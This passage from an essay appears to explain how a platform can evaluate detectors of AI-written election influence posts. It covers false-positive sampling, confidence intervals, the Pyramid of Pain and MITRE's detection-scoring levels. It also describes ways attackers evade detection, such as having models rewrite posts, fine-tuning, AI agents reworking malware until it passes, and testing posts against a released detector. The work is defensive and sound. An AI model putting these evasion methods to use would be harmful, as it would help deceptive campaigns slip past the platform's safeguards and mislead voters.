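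Recent posts matter when measuring false positives because people write differently during an election campaign, but some of those posts may come from the attackers. If 1 in 1,000 posts is an attack, a sample of 100,000 contains 100 attacks. A threshold that flags only 10 posts in that sample would catch at most 10 of them. The platform should investigate the accounts behind the highest-scoring posts before counting those posts as false positives. Reading the posts isn't enough, since people were barely better than chance at recognising tweets from a tuned model.

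The platform also has to decide what counts as harmless. Dawkins and colleagues note that AI can help people write in a language they don't know well. If the aim is to stop an influence campaign, a correctly detected AI post from such a person is still a false positive.

The defender should run both the imitations and the harmless posts through the platform's existing filters, then test the new detector on the posts that get through. Kaya and colleagues found that the malware left over after earlier checks was harder to recognise than malware in general. Suppose the platform's spam filter stops 600 of 1,000 imitation posts. If the new detector would catch 540 of those 600 and 160 of the remaining 400, it would catch 70% of all the imitations but only 40% of those it would receive in use.

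### Learning from 20 real posts

Finally, the platform runs the detector on its 20 real posts, and it flags 18. The observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. The lower end is the rate *p* at which the chance of 18 or more detections is only 2.5%:

190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰ = 0.025.

This gives *p* ≈ 0.68. The upper end of the interval is the detection rate at which the chance of 18 or fewer detections is 2.5%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases.

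| Real attacks detected | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but posts from one campaign are not. With a correlation of just 0.05 between their results, 200 posts would provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Even a precise figure for one campaign may not apply to the next, so five posts from each of four campaigns are more useful than 20 from one.

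The platform learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the detector caught 95% of the imitations but flags only 10 of the 20 real posts, the confidence interval for its detection rate on real posts is 27% to 73%, which excludes 95%. If it flags 18, the true rate could still be 95%, but it could also be 70%. The real posts also probably come from careless attackers. A detector that misses those attackers will probably miss careful ones too, but one that catches them may still miss careful ones.

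Yang and Menczer found a clear failure of this kind when they tried a text classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023. It needed at least 1,000 characters, so they joined tweets from the fox8 bots into longer texts. The bots had probably used OpenAI's own ChatGPT, yet most of the texts scored near zero, meaning they were classified as human-written. OpenAI later withdrew the tool.

The platform can study the posts its detector misses, generate variations on them and retrain, but those posts are no longer a fair test. Arp and colleagues found that 73% of the papers they reviewed had at least partly let training benefit from information that wouldn't be available in practice. The platform should record the detector's first result, keep the posts from at least one campaign unseen, and add new cases as investigators, other companies or honeypots supply them.

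### Signals that are costly to change

If these tests show that the platform can't imitate the attack well enough, or that even matched data wouldn't give it a useful detector, the platform can rely more on signals that attackers can't easily change, whichever model they use. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security analyst David Bianco, gives network defenders a well-known way to rank signals by how hard they are for an attacker to replace.

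| Level | Example | What the attacker must do if defenders block it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The digital fingerprint of one malicious file | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP address | The address of the attacker's server | Switch to another address |
| Domain name | evil.net | Register and host another name |
| Trace on a network or computer | A misplaced space in the name a program gives to websites | Find the mistake and fix the program |
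| Tool | A password cracker | Find or write another and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Logging in with a stolen password hash | Learn a new way of working |

Bianco was responding to a 2013 report on a Chinese hacking group. Many defenders had used the report's long list of domain names, but Bianco saw much less interest in its details of how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved, even though the group would have found that behaviour harder to change.

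MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense turned the idea into Summiting the Pyramid, a scoring system for detection rules. The levels below follow *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025). The examples involve scheduled tasks and AdFind, a program that lists the accounts and computers on a Windows network.

| Level | What the rule relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that is trivial to change | The file name adfind.exe |
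| 2 | A tool the attacker brings | Command options specific to AdFind |
| 3 | A tool already on the computer | Use of schtasks.exe, Windows' own scheduling program |
| 4 | Some ways of carrying out the technique | A direct edit to Windows' settings database to create a task |
| 5 | The technique itself | A trace left by every way of creating a task |

A rule that requires two signals together gets the lower of their scores, because the attacker needs to avoid only one. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of a rule that checks for both AdFind's options and the file name adfind.exe. An attacker can avoid it by renaming the file, so it scores 1. If the rule instead checks the original name stored inside the program, the attacker has to alter the program, and the score rises to 2. A letter after the score shows where in the system the evidence comes from, since attackers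 can bypass some sources more easily than others.

A detection rule that is hard to evade may also flag a lot of harmless activity. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) recommends starting with traces that appear however an attacker carries out a technique, choosing those most specific to attacks, and then adding exceptions that attackers can't easily exploit. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a calculator that scores robustness and precision separately. The calculator also counts how many of the known ways to carry out a technique a set of rules detects, such as two out of eight.

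#### How far this applies to AI misuse

The exact wording of a post would rank at the bottom of either scale, because an attacker can have a model rewrite it with almost no effort. A model's usual style would rank not much higher, because it comes from a tool the attacker brings, and a little fine-tuning can replace it. By this reasoning, most of this platform's effort has gone into a signal that attackers can easily change.

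Coordination is closer to the top. To make a policy look popular, a campaign needs many accounts to support it before the vote. It can vary the wording, use several models and avoid posting at the same moment, but it loses much of its effect if it uses fewer accounts or starts after the vote. Old accounts, phone numbers and servers also take money or time to replace. The platform records logins and connections, so an attacker can't simply rewrite them as they could a profile.

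These signals have weaknesses too, because real supporters also repeat slogans and organise before an election. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Determine Malice Through Context* (2025) addresses the same difficulty in networks, where attackers often use ordinary administrative tools and defenders need context to infer a motive. For the platform, that context could be that supposedly unrelated accounts share a device or a payment method.

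Trokhymovych and colleagues are more sceptical, and argue that methods based on account details and network patterns don't work against sophisticated AI bots. This is plausible for older signs such as very frequent or regular posting, which a campaign can easily change, but less convincing for signals that come from the campaign's purpose. Like Dawkins and colleagues, they recommend combining text with information about accounts and networks, which seems sensible because an attacker then has more to change.

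The scales also have nothing comparable for misuse that needs only one message, such as a forged document or a request for weapons instructions. Their rankings may need revising too. AI agents can now rewrite malware until security products stop detecting it, which makes tools easier to replace than they were in 2013.

The platform can estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to evade each signal. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who adapts to the detector and, where possible, knows how it works. A red team with that knowledge and a fixed budget could try to evade each signal, and the platform could record how much the team spent and how many people the evasive campaign would still reach.

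### What to publish

Outsiders can find mistakes that the makers of an emulation missed, but only if they can examine it. The air force recordings were public, so Mahoney and Chan could show that one byte was enough to identify many of the staged attacks. Arp and colleagues could test a packet-counting rule on Kitsune's data because its makers had released it. Garcia Cordero and colleagues made ID2T public partly because two earlier tools for generating attack traffic had become hard to find, so other researchers could not use them.

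Attackers can also learn from what researchers publish. Dawkins and colleagues shared their AI-generated tweets with other researchers, arguing that attackers probably fine-tune models already and can find easy instructions online. Trokhymovych and colleagues released their generation software and a trained detector but withheld their messages to protect users' privacy. They say the detector helps offset the risk of releasing the software.

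The detector may be more dangerous than the generation software, which uses well-known methods and so gives a capable attacker little that is new. With the detector, an attacker can test each post privately and publish only those that pass. Trokhymovych and colleagues prohibit using it to train models to evade detection, but they can't enforce this once people have downloaded it.

The platform could publish its prompts, the exact model versions and the results of every test, including failures. It could give vetted researchers access to the human posts and the detector under an agreement that protects users. It should keep its current detector and threshold private at least until after the election. It could release an old detector once the replacement relies on different signals.
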